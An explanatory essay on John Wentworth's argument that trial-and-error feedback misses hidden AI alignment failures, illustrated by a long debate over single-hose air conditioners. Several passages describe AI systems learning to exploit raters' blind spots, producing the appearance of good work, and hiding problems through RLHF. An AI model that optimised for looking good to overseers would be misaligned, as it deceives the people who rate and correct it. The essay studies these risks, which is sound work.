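# The air-conditioner argument against relying on feedback to catch AI alignment failures

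## What the air-conditioner post argues

John Wentworth researches AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, even where nobody is checking. In April 2022 he published *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He argued that trial and error will miss the alignment failures that matter most, using the example of an air conditioner that was highly rated but, in his view, badly designed.

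The view Wentworth was attacking concerns takeoff, which LessWrong's reference page *AI Takeoff* defines as a general AI's progress from some threshold, often roughly human ability, to being capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. A slow takeoff lasts years, while a fast one takes much less time. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who became Wentworth's main critic in this dispute, prefers to measure takeoff speed by economic growth. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reproduces his definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes a couple of decades to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would feel very fast to people living through it. But they would have a few years with AI systems that were already transforming the economy and had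 not yet far surpassed humans.

Many people find those years reassuring because they leave room to iterate: to build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth admits that this idea has a lot of intuitive appeal, since other industries seem to work this way. OpenAI has made a version of it company policy. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected general AI to arrive as a sudden jump, and it initially held back its GPT-2 model partly for that reason. It now expects a continuous series of steadily more useful systems, in which developers make each system safe by learning from the one before, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

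Wentworth doesn't object to iteration where it works. In his August 2022 follow-up, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he wrote that if iteration can handle alignment, humanity probably survives. He doubts the "seeing what goes wrong" part of iteration.

### One hose or two

For his example, Wentworth searched Amazon for air conditioners and sorted them by average customer rating. He scrolled past a couple of pages of evaporative coolers and one used window unit to a portable air conditioner rated 4.7 out of 5 stars. Its picture showed a single hose running to the window.

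The two-hose design is better than the single-hose design he objected to. Like a fridge, an air conditioner pumps heat from the air on one side to the air on the other. A portable unit stands inside the room it is cooling, so it needs a way to reach outdoor air. A two-hose unit draws outdoor air in through one hose, adds heat from the room and blows it back out through the other. Room air passes through separate vents and comes out cooler, without mixing with the outdoor air.

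A single-hose unit draws in air from the room, splits it into two streams, and pumps heat from one to the other. It then blows the cool stream back into the room and the hot stream out of the window. Because the room is steadily losing air, its pressure drops slightly, and outdoor air leaks in through gaps all over the building. This leakage is called infiltration. Since people mostly run air conditioners on hot days, the air leaking in is usually hot.

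Some early readers took Wentworth to mean that the machine does not cool at all, so he added a clarification that it does cool a room on net. As he explained later that month in *Preregistration*, the exhaust leaves the building much hotter than the outdoor air that replaces it, so more heat goes out than comes in. He objected that the design is "stupidly inefficient", to a degree that buyers would not plausibly accept if they understood it, given how little a second hose costs. The size of that inefficiency became the most contested number in the debate.

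The buyers were happy, and only 4 of the 104 reviews gave one star. Amazon marked the reviews on the product page as verified purchases. Wentworth assumed that some were fake, but he did not think fakes could hold up a 4.7 rating if most customers had noticed how bad the machine was. He also granted that it had real advantages, since it rolls on wheels and one hose is easier to fit than two. He was struck that none of the reviews mentioned hot air being drawn into the house. Even the one-star reviewers apparently had not worked out why the machine performed badly.

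His explanation is that a customer stands in front of the unit, feels cold air and concludes that it works. The customer may not notice that the rest of the house is still hot, or may blame the weather. One commenter under the post described a similar experience. They read a batch of Costco reviews, none of which mentioned the problem, and bought a single-hose unit. It disappointed them, and they tried and failed to push the cool air into other rooms with fans. They only realized the cause one day while their mind was wandering.

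Wentworth observed the rating and the fact that the reviews don't mention the leak. He interprets the omission as a sign that buyers didn't know about the leak, rather than that they knew and didn't much care.

### From air conditioners to AI

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Feedback fixes a problem only when people notice it and trace it to the right cause. Otherwise they don't complain or pay extra for a better design, and manufacturers have no economic reason to change anything.
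2. Many industries therefore carry hidden flaws: serious problems that the people judging a product do not notice, or blame on something else.
3. AI will carry hidden flaws too, even if it advances slowly.
4. The hard part of alignment consists of such flaws. Developers will probably fix the visible problems anyway.
5. Iteration therefore helps mainly with the part of alignment that was already easy. If the point of a slow takeoff was to allow more iteration, takeoff speed matters little.

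Wentworth offers observations only for his claim about existing industries. He says most charities have a mediocre impact, but donors keep giving because they can't see that impact, though he allows that they care about other things as well. For medicine, he cites a replication rate below 50%, meaning that fewer than half of research findings hold up when other researchers repeat the work. When doctors expect a treatment to have only a small effect, they can't easily tell from their own patients whether it works, so useless treatments stay in use. Wentworth also worked in the business-software industry, where he found that success depends mostly on how good a product looks to the managers who buy it. Those managers get excellent dashboards and sales pitches, but in his experience the software itself is usually bad.

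He then extrapolates, saying the pattern "presumably" extends to industries he knows less well. In *Preregistration* he called the air-conditioner example cherry-picked. He concluded that being right about it would add only weak support to his general picture, because anyone can find one good example of almost anything, but that being wrong about an example he had picked himself would count noticeably against the picture.

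Wentworth readily agreed in the comments that experts know about the single-hose problem. The machines sell anyway because the feedback that reaches the manufacturer comes from ordinary buyers. He meant the case to illustrate flaws that a typical consumer misses, and extrapolated from there to flaws that people with more expertise miss.

He also argues that two obvious remedies, regulation and waiting, would not solve the problem. Regulation only moves it from the consumer to the regulator, who will act on whatever is obvious to the regulator. A regulator may know more than a layperson, but somebody has to appoint regulators who do, and politicians are often poor judges of expertise. Waiting would not help either, he says, because people who failed to notice their air conditioner pulling in hot air this summer will not start noticing just because a few years go by.

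Wentworth later applied similar reasoning to legal liability in a comment under *Preregistration*. He said that if people generally notice problems, making AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause would do a lot of good and push the companies to build safety teams with real power. If the important problems are hard to notice, he expected liability mostly to produce AI systems whose bad behaviour is too subtle for anyone to sue over.

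### Why human approval makes it worse

The claim that the hard part of alignment consists of hidden flaws rests mainly on an argument about how developers train AI systems, not on the air-conditioner example. The most basic approach is to collect human judgements of what is good or bad and train a system to do the things judged good. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.

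Wentworth sees two ways that training on human feedback can fail. First, raters make mistakes. When they label something bad as good, training rewards the system for doing it, and the system ends up aiming at what looks good to the raters. Second, a system may learn strategies that earn good ratings in training and then do something else in a new setting. He concedes that this second failure is less directly about whether problems are obvious, but points out that if developers could foresee it, they could easily avoid it by not releasing the system. He thinks they can't foresee it because watching how a system behaves in training does not reveal how it will behave elsewhere.

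*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives a more everyday example of the problem with ratings. A software executive, worried about bugs, pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks them for changes that increase it. The developers learn to make the software fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers' experience is as bad as before and probably gets worse over time, because nobody is finding the bugs. Some problems may get fixed, but the rest become harder to see. Wentworth thinks RLHF does the same thing to AI. He called it the only alignment strategy he knew of that actively breaks the loop of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He expected this to happen even with weak models, because people overlook things in systematic ways and models will learn to exploit this in training.

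Single-hose air conditioners are cheap and convenient, and their main drawback happens to be hard to spot, without anyone having to design them to fool buyers. RLHF goes further because the training process itself favours flaws that raters miss, since the flaws they catch lower the model's reward and the others don't. This is a theoretical prediction based on what the training rewards, and Wentworth's two essays support it with analogies rather than experiments on AI models.

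Wentworth also considers the objection that big problems will be obvious. He accepts that hidden flaws in human industries can only get so bad, because people notice a real disaster. But he argues that AI will eventually be far more capable than any human industry and will optimise much harder, which here means searching more effectively for whatever scores best on its target. If the target is human approval, the difference between looking good and being good then becomes very important. A weak optimiser often has to do a decent job to look as if it has done one. For example, an air conditioner that blew no cold air at all would get one-star reviews. A strong enough optimiser can find ways to produce the appearance of a good job directly, and would put its effort into that.

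Wentworth calls the end point "Potemkin village world", a world that looks wonderful but has nothing behind the façade. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. Wentworth suggests that this world might not even contain living people, since even generally happy people sometimes look less than perfectly happy. This is the most speculative part of the essay, and it depends on the AI being vastly more capable than human institutions and pursuing the appearance of good results rather than good results themselves.

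In the August follow-up, Wentworth addressed a related doubt, that real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity is still here. He agreed that they do, and added that the public tends to learn of the important problems only after a disaster. He wrote that humanity has survived only because it was hard for humans to wipe out the species with twentieth-century capabilities.

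In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth concludes that a slow takeoff would not make alignment importantly easier, "at least not due to the ability to iterate". His argument leaves open whether it could still help in other ways. The conclusion matters for what AI safety researchers work on. If serious problems usually go unnoticed, researchers could easily miss the fatal ones too, and Wentworth would have them invest heavily in deep understanding, especially in theory that helps them work out which questions to ask. If people usually notice serious problems and fix them, researchers can get further by making each problem a little more visible and helping existing institutions deal with it. At one point in the debate, his critics almost convinced him that he had the air-conditioner example wrong, and he began working out which questions about AI strategy he would have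 to reopen.

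## Is the single-hose air conditioner really that bad?

Christiano agreed that people can hide alignment problems instead of fixing them, even when they have plenty of time to iterate, but he disputed the example. In a comment under *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, he estimated that a single-hose unit loses 25–30% of the cooling that a two-hose unit would provide. He thought many buyers would sensibly accept that loss for an easier setup. Wentworth found the figure ridiculous. He expected a second hose to roughly double the cooling, which would mean a single-hose unit loses about 50%.

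### Two models of the leak

Christiano's formula tracks the heat that air carries out of the room and back in. Air that the unit blows out of the window removes heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. An equal amount of outdoor air then leaks in, and brings back heat in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the work that the leak undoes:

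efficiency loss = (outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

Suppose it is 90°F outdoors and 80°F indoors, and the exhaust is 130°F. The air going out is 50°F hotter than the room and the air coming in is 10°F hotter, so the loss is 10/50, or 20%. On a 100°F day with the room at 70°F, the loss rises to 30/60, or 50%. The loss also depends on the exhaust temperature, and Christiano took the 130°F figure from what people had reported online.

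Wentworth's model in *Preregistration* treats the room's air as an equal mix of cold air from the unit and hot air from outdoors, so the room settles halfway between their temperatures. A second hose stops the hot air from coming in, so the room cools to the temperature of the air from the unit. If it is 100°F outdoors and the unit blows out air at 60°F, the room ends up at 80°F with one hose and 60°F with two, so the second hose doubles the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors.

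This only works if the cold stream stays at the same temperature however warm the room is, which Wentworth himself flagged as the most doubtful part. One commenter assumed instead that the unit cools whatever air it takes in by a fixed number of degrees, and found that the single-hose design then loses no cooling power at all. The commenter acknowledged that this can't be right either. Both versions ignore heat coming through the walls, and without that heat a two-hose unit that always took off 15 degrees would go on cooling the room forever. But comparing the two showed that the factor of two came from Wentworth's assumption about the cold air. After Christiano and another commenter explained the reasoning behind the formula, Wentworth largely accepted it, and the remaining disagreement was about which temperatures to put in.

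### What the official rating counts

Christiano also relied on the cooling capacity that manufacturers report under a US Department of Energy test, which does count infiltration. From a handful of products and comparison sites, he estimated that single-hose units scored about 10–15% lower than similar two-hose ones. Wentworth read the rules and found that the gap was so small because of the temperatures used in the test. The test assumes 80°F indoors and puts 80% of the weight on an outdoor temperature of 83°F and only 20% on 95°F, so for most of the rating the air leaking in is just 3°F warmer than the room. He questioned whether anyone would set up a portable air conditioner to cool a room from 83°F to 80°F.

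The weights have a better basis than he suggested. In *Energy Conservation Program* (2015), the Department of Energy took the hottest 750 hours of the year in each state, which is about how long it expects a unit to run, and found an average outdoor temperature of 83°F. Wentworth thought the 95°F condition represented those hours. The department then split the hours above 80°F into milder and hotter groups, and about 80% fell in the milder group. The Department of Energy (2016) based its final test on this proposal. Still, Christiano agreed that the test was too generous to single-hose units. Its weights imply an average difference of 5.4°F between outdoors and indoors, and he thought 10°F was more realistic. Correcting for that brought his estimate back to 25–30%.

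Some manufacturers had wanted an even gentler test. De'Longhi objected that temperatures of 95°F and above make up only 2.2% of the cooling season. If the department counted infiltration, De'Longhi and the appliance makers' association wanted it to assume the incoming air was 70°F. Friedrich, another manufacturer, pointed out that people are unlikely to need an air conditioner when it is 70°F outside. De'Longhi also argued that the replacement air might come from a basement, or from a room that other equipment had already cooled.

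California's large utilities supported counting infiltration, and a coalition of efficiency and consumer groups wanted the department to assume the infiltrating air was at 95°F. The coalition argued that all the air ultimately comes from outdoors, and that much of it probably leaks in around the window fitting. The department largely agreed, since the window brackets in its sample typically had no seal. It also didn't want to credit a portable unit for cooling that another machine had done. It kept the 95°F condition but added an 83°F condition and gave it most of the weight.

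By then the Department of Energy had run its own laboratory tests, published in *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* (2014). Its testers put portable units in an 80°F chamber and let air from a second, "outdoor" chamber replace the air they blew out. They tested four of the units at several temperatures. The table shows the cooling in Btu per hour, the usual measure of an air conditioner's power, next to the result of the standard industry test, which ignored the incoming outdoor air.

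| Unit | Leak ignored | 95°F air leaking in | 87°F air | 82°F air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hose, smaller | 6,600 | −640 | 4,050 | 7,040 |
| Single-hose, larger | 9,510 | 1,840 | 7,810 | 10,470 |
| Two-hose, first | 8,600 | 3,380 | 6,270 | 7,800 |
| Two-hose, second | 7,210 | 3,440 | 6,400 | 8,150 |

When the air leaking in was 95°F, the smaller single-hose unit added more heat to the chamber than it removed, as did another single-hose unit tested only at that temperature. At 87°F, the single-hose units delivered 61% and 82% of their cooling in the industry test, compared with 73% and 89% for the two-hose units. At 82°F, most of the loss disappeared, partly because the incoming air was drier than the air in the chamber. These results support Wentworth's view in a severe heat wave and Christiano's on an ordinary summer day.

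The sample was tiny, and heat escaping from uninsulated hoses caused part of the loss in both designs. The tests also show that real two-hose units fall short of the ideal one in both men's models. Both two-hose units drew more than a third of their exhaust air from the room, so they too caused outside air to leak in. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency rules, likewise says the second duct brings in only "some" of that exhaust air from outside.

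The rules have changed since the debate. The Department of Energy published the first US efficiency standard for portable air conditioners, covering both designs, in January 2020 and gave manufacturers until January 2025 to comply, according to NEEA's *Portable AC Standard Evaluation Report* (2025). The test still counts infiltration, and its text on FindLaw requires separate ratings for a unit that can run with either one hose or two. The department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) added a new test, meant to be more representative, as the basis for any future standards. In 2025 the department proposed to stop regulating portable air conditioners, which would end both the standard and the testing, according to *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

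A rating only helps buyers who see it. Habryka, another commenter, found in 2022 that most of Amazon's top-ranked listings left out the adjusted capacity. Christiano found the adjusted capacity on four of the six products he checked that were related to Wentworth's example. The listing for Wentworth's example left it out, but gave a mediocre efficiency score and described the unit as "super efficient".

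### Wirecutter's thermometers and Wentworth's bedroom

The product-review site Wirecutter had tested a unit that can run with one hose or two, and found little difference. Wentworth was sure something was wrong with the test. He first guessed that the reviewers had run it in cool spring weather near Boston, but Christiano found that their description of the method suggested it had been reasonably hot. Wentworth then noticed that they had placed their thermometers 3 and 6 feet from the unit, where the readings could easily miss warm air on the far side of the room. Christiano thought temperatures inside the room would still reflect most of the leak. Wirecutter's top pick was a two-hose design that runs both ducts inside one large hose, at roughly three times the price of the unit Wentworth had criticised, and its budget pick had a single hose.

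Wentworth planned his own test and published his method and prediction beforehand. He would fit a cardboard duct as a second hose to a single-hose unit he had owned since 2019, run it in a bedroom of about 250 square feet, and measure how far below the outdoor temperature the room settled. He was about 90% confident that the gap would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his median guess was that it would double. Christiano's figure of a 25–30% loss with one hose is equivalent to a gap 33–43% larger with two.

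Both predictions were wrong, as Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). On low fan, the room was 20.6°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, a gain of 10%. On high fan, it was 18.7°F cooler with one hose and 22.2°F cooler with two, a gain of 19%. But the room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the air conditioner off, so the machine did not cause most of the difference. Wentworth suspected that the main cause was cooler neighbouring rooms, and that the building also warmed up slowly.

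Wentworth then set aside his preregistered measure and compared each run with the one where the unit was off. On high fan, one hose had cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, which is the factor of two he had expected. Christiano's formula now supported the same conclusion, because the exhaust in single-hose mode turned out to be only 98–100°F. Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data.

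They pointed out that he had done the run with the unit off in the evening, when it was 82°F outdoors, and the others at 85–88°F. One commenter allowed for this by comparing each run with the outdoor temperature and then subtracting the 13.1°F. On high fan, that leaves 5.6°F of cooling with one hose and 9.1°F with two, so the second hose adds about 60%. On low, the figures are 7.5°F and 9.6°F, a gain of about 30%.

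Another commenter pointed out that a building takes about a day to respond, so each setup should run for longer. Even with fairly expensive equipment, this commenter had seen errors of about 1°C (1.8°F) in a similar experiment. On high fan, the second hose had made Wentworth's bedroom only 2.5°F cooler. His data suggest that the hose helps, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a 30% gain from a 100% gain. A third commenter proposed a better test, which was to hold the room at one temperature, switch setups from day to day and measure electricity use with a $30 plug-in meter.

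### The 40% estimate

The most useful corrections came from a commenter, denkenberger, who had studied infiltration while working as an energy-efficiency consultant. Air normally leaks both into and out of a building. A single-hose air conditioner lowers the indoor pressure by blowing air outside, so more air leaks in and less leaks out. If the exhaust is small compared with the building's natural leakage, the extra inflow is only about half the exhaust. In a small, tightly sealed home, the extra inflow would nearly equal the exhaust.

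The second correction is that humidity makes the leak worse. An air conditioner has to condense water out of humid air as well as cool it. At 85°F and 50% relative humidity, condensation accounts for roughly 40% of the heat that the unit must remove from the incoming air. Denkenberger thought this mattered a great deal in the southeastern United States and less around San Francisco, where Wentworth had used his unit.

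Christiano later combined the corrections for a room at 70°F on an 85°F day. His original formula, with exhaust at 130°F, gives a loss of 15/60, or 25%. Lowering the exhaust to 100°F doubles that to 50%. Counting only half the exhaust as extra inflow brings it back to 25%, and humidity multiplies it by about one and a half. The result is a little under 40%, and he gave 40% as his and Wentworth's best theoretical estimate. He thought the loss was too hard to measure in the home experiment. Both agreed that 10% was too low, but Christiano saw no sound way to get a better figure from the data. Wentworth endorsed this summary.

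A 40% loss means that the two-hose unit cools 67% more. That is well above Christiano's prediction and past Wentworth's threshold of 50%, though short of double. Judged by that number alone, Wentworth was closer to right than most of his critics had expected. But the 100°F exhaust came from a single unit that Christiano suspected was unusually bad. With exhaust at 130°F, the same steps give a loss of only about 19%. Denkenberger's first correction would also make the government's laboratory figures less severe, because the testers let in as much outdoor air as the units blew out. Christiano had missed the pressure effect entirely, and he guessed that his reasoning about AI was wrong in many similar ways.

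### Are buyers making a mistake?

Whether buyers chose badly depends on the price of avoiding the loss as well as its size. Wentworth argued that they did choose badly, since a hose costs about $20 on Amazon and the air conditioner costs $300–500. He said the improvement would have to be well below 30% before he would hesitate. A commenter who had worked on federal efficiency rules added that a second hose can make sense even for buyers who don't care about their electricity bill. If it adds 15% to the price and 25% to the cooling, a smaller two-hose unit gives them more cooling for their money.

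Readers with engineering experience replied that the hose is only part of the cost. A two-hose unit has to keep two streams of air apart, which takes more internal ducting and a second fan, and the fan adds noise. Air has to move faster through a narrow intake hose than through open vents. Both hoses must also fit into a window panel that works in small windows. A company that only added a hose to an existing model might end up with a poor two-hose unit that reviewers would mark down and bargain hunters would never see. Wentworth didn't believe any of this could outweigh the benefit, even if the true cost was $40. His own unit took a second duct without internal changes because it already had two separate intakes. But he had planned a cardboard duct about a foot square, far wider than a normal hose and not something a manufacturer could sell.

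One commenter had bought a single-hose unit knowing that two-hose models existed and were probably better. It was cheaper, so they could have it sooner, and they expected to move it and hook it up again every day. They also felt like spending the money only on hot days, when they wanted a unit immediately. This is a counterexample to the idea that nobody would choose the design if they recognised its flaw, although people who debate thermodynamics on LessWrong are not typical shoppers.

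Another commenter found that only 3 of the 694 one-hose or two-hose models at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses. They took this as strong evidence that the market was meeting people's needs, since a Dutch household may run an air conditioner for only a few days a year. But I would expect the same mix of models if Dutch buyers had never heard of infiltration.

 

Christiano argued that people judge an air conditioner by how cool the room gets, and the room temperature already reflects most of the leak. They miss the warming of the rest of the building, which many of them care less about. He guessed that buyers overestimate the machine's value by about 10% on average, and by about 30% in extreme cases. This is a good reply to the claim that cold air from the vent fools people, but it doesn't fully answer Wentworth. A buyer who can feel that the room is too warm still has no two-hose unit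 to compare it with, and may never learn how much a second hose would have helped.

### What one chosen example can show

Wentworth had already conceded that an example he picked himself could offer only weak support, but after the experiment he argued that such products can't be very rare, or he wouldn't have found one. That depends on how many products he had come across, because someone who has bought hundreds may remember one with a baffling design even if such designs are uncommon. His argument is slightly stronger because he found this one by buying it, not by searching for a product that fitted his theory.

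Some readers gave the example more weight. One was about to change their views on AI because they were surprised that a top-rated product might succeed by deceiving its buyers. Christiano's objections then moved them the other way, towards thinking that making a good product is sometimes the easiest way to satisfy customers. The later 40% estimate suggests that this second shift was also too quick. Christiano saw the episode as typical of overconfident claims about society's failures, where the problem is often real but messier and smaller than the critic says.

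Another commenter suggested a more informative test, which is to take many top-rated goods and services and count how many have serious side effects that customers' opinions don't reflect. That would begin to show how common hidden flaws are. The test would also need to cover flaws that buyers noticed and manufacturers fixed, which are easy to overlook because the bad versions are no longer on sale.

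## Would more time reveal the hidden problems?

Hidden flaws could be common and still do little harm if a few extra years were enough to find them. Wentworth thought extra years wouldn't help. In a comment on *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson replied, "This is the important part and it seems wrong." He said a community of researchers would be looking for the hard problems and would find more of them with more time. He added that problems can be hidden to different degrees. Developers might miss one after weeks of adversarial training (exposing a model to inputs that tend to make it misbehave) but catch it after months or years.

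### The 20% that nobody finds

Wentworth answered with a toy model. A group of people with fixed skills is looking for the problems in some system, and can find 80% of them given enough time. They find half of those in the first week, another quarter over the next two weeks, another eighth over the four weeks after that, and so on. They never find the remaining 20%, because it doesn't occur to them to ask the right questions. Wentworth didn't mean the numbers to be realistic. They fit a simple formula, with t in weeks:

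share found = 0.8 × t / (t + 1)

The group has found 40% of the problems after one week, 70% after seven weeks and about 79% after two and a half years. Both of Davidson's points hold in this model, since more time always reveals more problems and some take a year to find. But almost everything still hidden after two and a half years will stay hidden. Wentworth concluded that Davidson had to establish the stronger claim that the group would eventually find every fatal problem.

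Davidson thought he needed much less than that. He argued that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so there is some chance that every fatal problem can be found and that people would find the last one if they had extra time. Wentworth replied that it would be "one hell of a miracle" if the number of fatal problems that can't be found were exactly zero.

Nobody in the thread worked out what the model implies for survival, which depends on finding every fatal problem. Suppose there are five, and the formula gives the group's chance of having found each one, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that the group has found all five, first with Wentworth's timescale and then with years in place of weeks.

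| Time spent looking | Half the findable problems take a week | Half take a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 6 months | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2½ years | 32% | 6% |
| 10 years | 32% | 20% |
| No limit | 33% | 33% |

On Wentworth's timescale, extending the search from six months to ten years adds about five percentage points to the chance of finding every fatal problem. On the slower timescale, it raises that chance from almost zero to one in five. The maximum is 33% because the calculation assumes five fatal problems and a 20% chance that any given problem is unfindable. If only 5% of problems were unfindable, the maximum would be 77%. With 20 fatal problems and Wentworth's 20% assumption, it would be about 1%.

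The ceiling also depends on whether the problems are hidden for the same reason. If finding any of the five requires the same missing idea, the group finds either all of them or none, and the ceiling rises to 80%. So the dispute is about how long the findable problems take to find and how many problems would never be found, and both are assumptions in the toy model.

### Minutes, decades or never

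Another commenter, Ege Erdil, asked Wentworth whether he thought the chance of a major alignment failure was about the same for a six-month takeoff as for a ten-year one, or only that it never fell below some level. Wentworth said it was about the same. He said six months would reveal the vast majority of the problems that anyone was going to notice, and another 49.5 years would reveal only a few more. He pointed out that the hidden flaws in charities and medical research had lasted for at least a century.

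Erdil didn't see why missing a problem for six months should predict missing it for 50 years. If you start with no strong view about how quickly people notice a problem, six months without anyone noticing suggests that it takes a year or more. To conclude that people will probably never notice it, you have to assume that nearly all problems are either very easy or very hard to notice.

Wentworth did assume this, putting a spike of probability on problems that people notice at a rate of exactly zero. He gave the analogy of a coin that lands heads 50 times in a row, which he said probably has heads on both sides rather than a small but real chance of tails.

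Erdil accepted that such a spike was reasonable, but it only means that the chance of failure never falls below some level, however long takeoff lasts. It could still take weeks or decades to fall to that level, as in the two columns of the table, which both end at 33%. Wentworth suggested that the risk gets close to its minimum after about a week. Erdil saw only one argument for such a short time, and he didn't find it persuasive.

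That argument was about mental tools, such as knowing to ask where the replacement air comes from or whether a medical finding replicates. Wentworth thinks people either have these tools or they don't. Young people may pick them up, but most adults rarely add new ones after leaving school, so they notice a problem within minutes or not at all. Erdil answered that people can trace a problem without understanding it. The Romans didn't know how malaria spreads, but they connected it with bad air. A connection like that might take 50 years to make. He also doubted that "most people" was the right comparison, since the people working on alignment are far from typical.

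Wentworth's own examples fit Erdil's view better, because people did find the flaws, though it took a long time. The Costco customer who bought a single-hose unit eventually worked out what was wrong with it. Christiano said that public discussion of single-hose units had clearly improved over time, and the Department of Energy had started to count infiltration in its test. Even the replication rate that Wentworth cites for medicine is known only because researchers eventually checked.

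That helps the optimists less than it might seem to. "Bad air" was the wrong explanation for malaria, and scientists identified mosquitoes as the carriers only in the 1890s. If a typical hidden flaw takes decades to find, people will miss most of them during a four-year takeoff. Even if Wentworth is wrong that time makes no difference, he could still be right that a slow takeoff wouldn't provide enough of it.

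### What people could do with the extra years

Davidson then suggested three uses for a period when AI systems are powerful but not yet far beyond humans. Researchers could demonstrate alignment problems to convince leading AI scientists that safety work matters, test alignment proposals on capable systems, and have those systems help with alignment research.

Wentworth replied that demonstrations help only with problems people can see, and that trying out a proposal is useful only if people can detect when it fails. This repeats his original premise, so anyone who doubts that premise has no reason to accept the reply. Researchers who look for failures may see things that customers don't.

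He gave a different answer about AI doing alignment research. People do most of the work on a task until AI becomes about as good as they are, and then AI does most of it. He expected this switch to happen at about the same time for alignment research and AI research in general, because the two are technically similar. He expected AI to then improve itself so fast that there would be no time to use its help with alignment.

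Davidson objected that AI automating half of both kinds of research could help with alignment before the runaway stage, even though it would also bring that stage closer. Davidson also argued that a leading project could choose to spend its AI labour on alignment, and that AI might be better at alignment work than at improving AI, or alignment work might need less computing power.

Wentworth's answer also assumes a fast takeoff, although his post was about slow ones. Davidson didn't mention this problem. If AI systems do most research for several years without a fast takeoff, Wentworth's objection no longer applies, and the remaining question is whether people can verify the alignment work those systems produce.

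Steven Byrnes questioned a different step, the claim that developers will probably solve the visible problems by default. He wrote that an AI copying itself around the internet and causing blackouts would be an obvious problem, and that he still worried about it. Pandemics have been an obvious problem for millennia, but humanity hasn't solved them or even taken obvious precautions such as ending gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Wentworth called this a good example and conceded that even obvious problems might go unsolved. Byrnes added that a more competent humanity would still face obvious problems whose solutions are extremely hard to find.

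People need time to fix problems as well as to find them, a point from that exchange that the toy model leaves out. If a visible problem takes five years of research to solve, a slow takeoff could provide those years. But pandemics also show that people can have plenty of time and not use it.

### Failures that testing doesn't show

Extra time never does harm in the toy model, but it could if training hides problems, as Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He thought one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail was for a company to train away the problems it noticed without fixing their causes. After 50 rounds of this, the company might feel safer than it did after five, even though it had less reason to.

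Other failures don't occur during testing. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as promised, and he shares the plans online. He never asked whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but his request didn't call for that information. Testing the generator more carefully as a power source would not have led him to ask.

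Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test could not have revealed that the lead was making people less intelligent and more aggressive, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large population. Public use of the petrol became, in effect, that test. People did eventually find the flaw, so it doesn't belong in his unfindable 20%. But they found it after the damage, which would be too late if the damage were permanent. When someone objected that anything capable of killing everyone would be more obvious than lead, he replied that the final blow might be obvious while the slow changes that made it possible were not.

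Wentworth's last example comes from Christiano's earlier writing on goals that are hard to measure. You can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano described a future in which people keep patching their measures of success until the job becomes too complex for them. Wentworth shares this worry, but one commenter found it odd for him to base his near-certainty on it, because Christiano considers the effect much less decisive.

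### Does iteration either work or fail?

The August essay also advises researchers to focus on the worlds where iteration can't solve alignment, since humanity will probably be fine in the others. A commenter objected that this treats iteration as something that either works or fails, when techniques like RLHF fix some problems and hide others. The commenter argued that such techniques might be enough if alignment isn't too hard.

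Wentworth replied that companies already iterate without help from alignment researchers. Customers complain, engineers log bugs and testers look for faults. He argued that extra research of the same kind matters only if these efforts fall just short, which he thought very unlikely, writing that "we are unlikely to hit/miss by a little bit". He put the chance that relying on iteration would fail at close to 1. The commenter answered that researchers might still do the most good in the close cases, even if those make up only 5% of the possibilities.

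I think the commenter is right about this, since a 5% chance of making the difference is a lot when everyone's survival is at stake. Researchers can also improve how companies iterate. For example, a company could set aside some safety tests and never train against them, so that a model couldn't pass them just because it was trained to.

Another commenter said that the real danger was an irreversible catastrophe, and that takeoff speed only determines how many attempts people get before one. They get none in an extremely fast takeoff and some in a slow one, but those may not be enough, and the problem keeps changing as the systems become more capable. Wentworth agreed. This is a modest but convincing case for preferring a slow takeoff, and it doesn't depend on iteration being likely to work.

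Christiano had drawn a related distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic alignment researchers. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, the first where failure would be permanent, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study. They also had standards, which they could not yet meet, for understanding how AI systems work internally.

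Christiano thought the unusual difficulty was that people can build powerful AI without first solving alignment. A bridge builder who gets the engineering wrong ends up without a bridge, but an AI company can get alignment wrong and still have a product. He concluded that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for science. Wentworth would agree about institutions, but he is much less hopeful about what scientists can learn from experiments.

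### Theory or experiment

Wentworth's alternative to trial and error is theory. He told Davidson that people will never find many problems while they treat an AI system as a black box, trying things and watching what comes out. They could find those problems with mathematical tools for looking inside the system, and he thought it was possible to build tools good enough to find all of them.

He accepted that more time would help. But he didn't think it had to be time with powerful AI, because theorists could get feedback about as good from other goal-directed systems that already exist. On this view, ten more years before takeoff would be worth about as much as a takeoff that lasts ten years longer.

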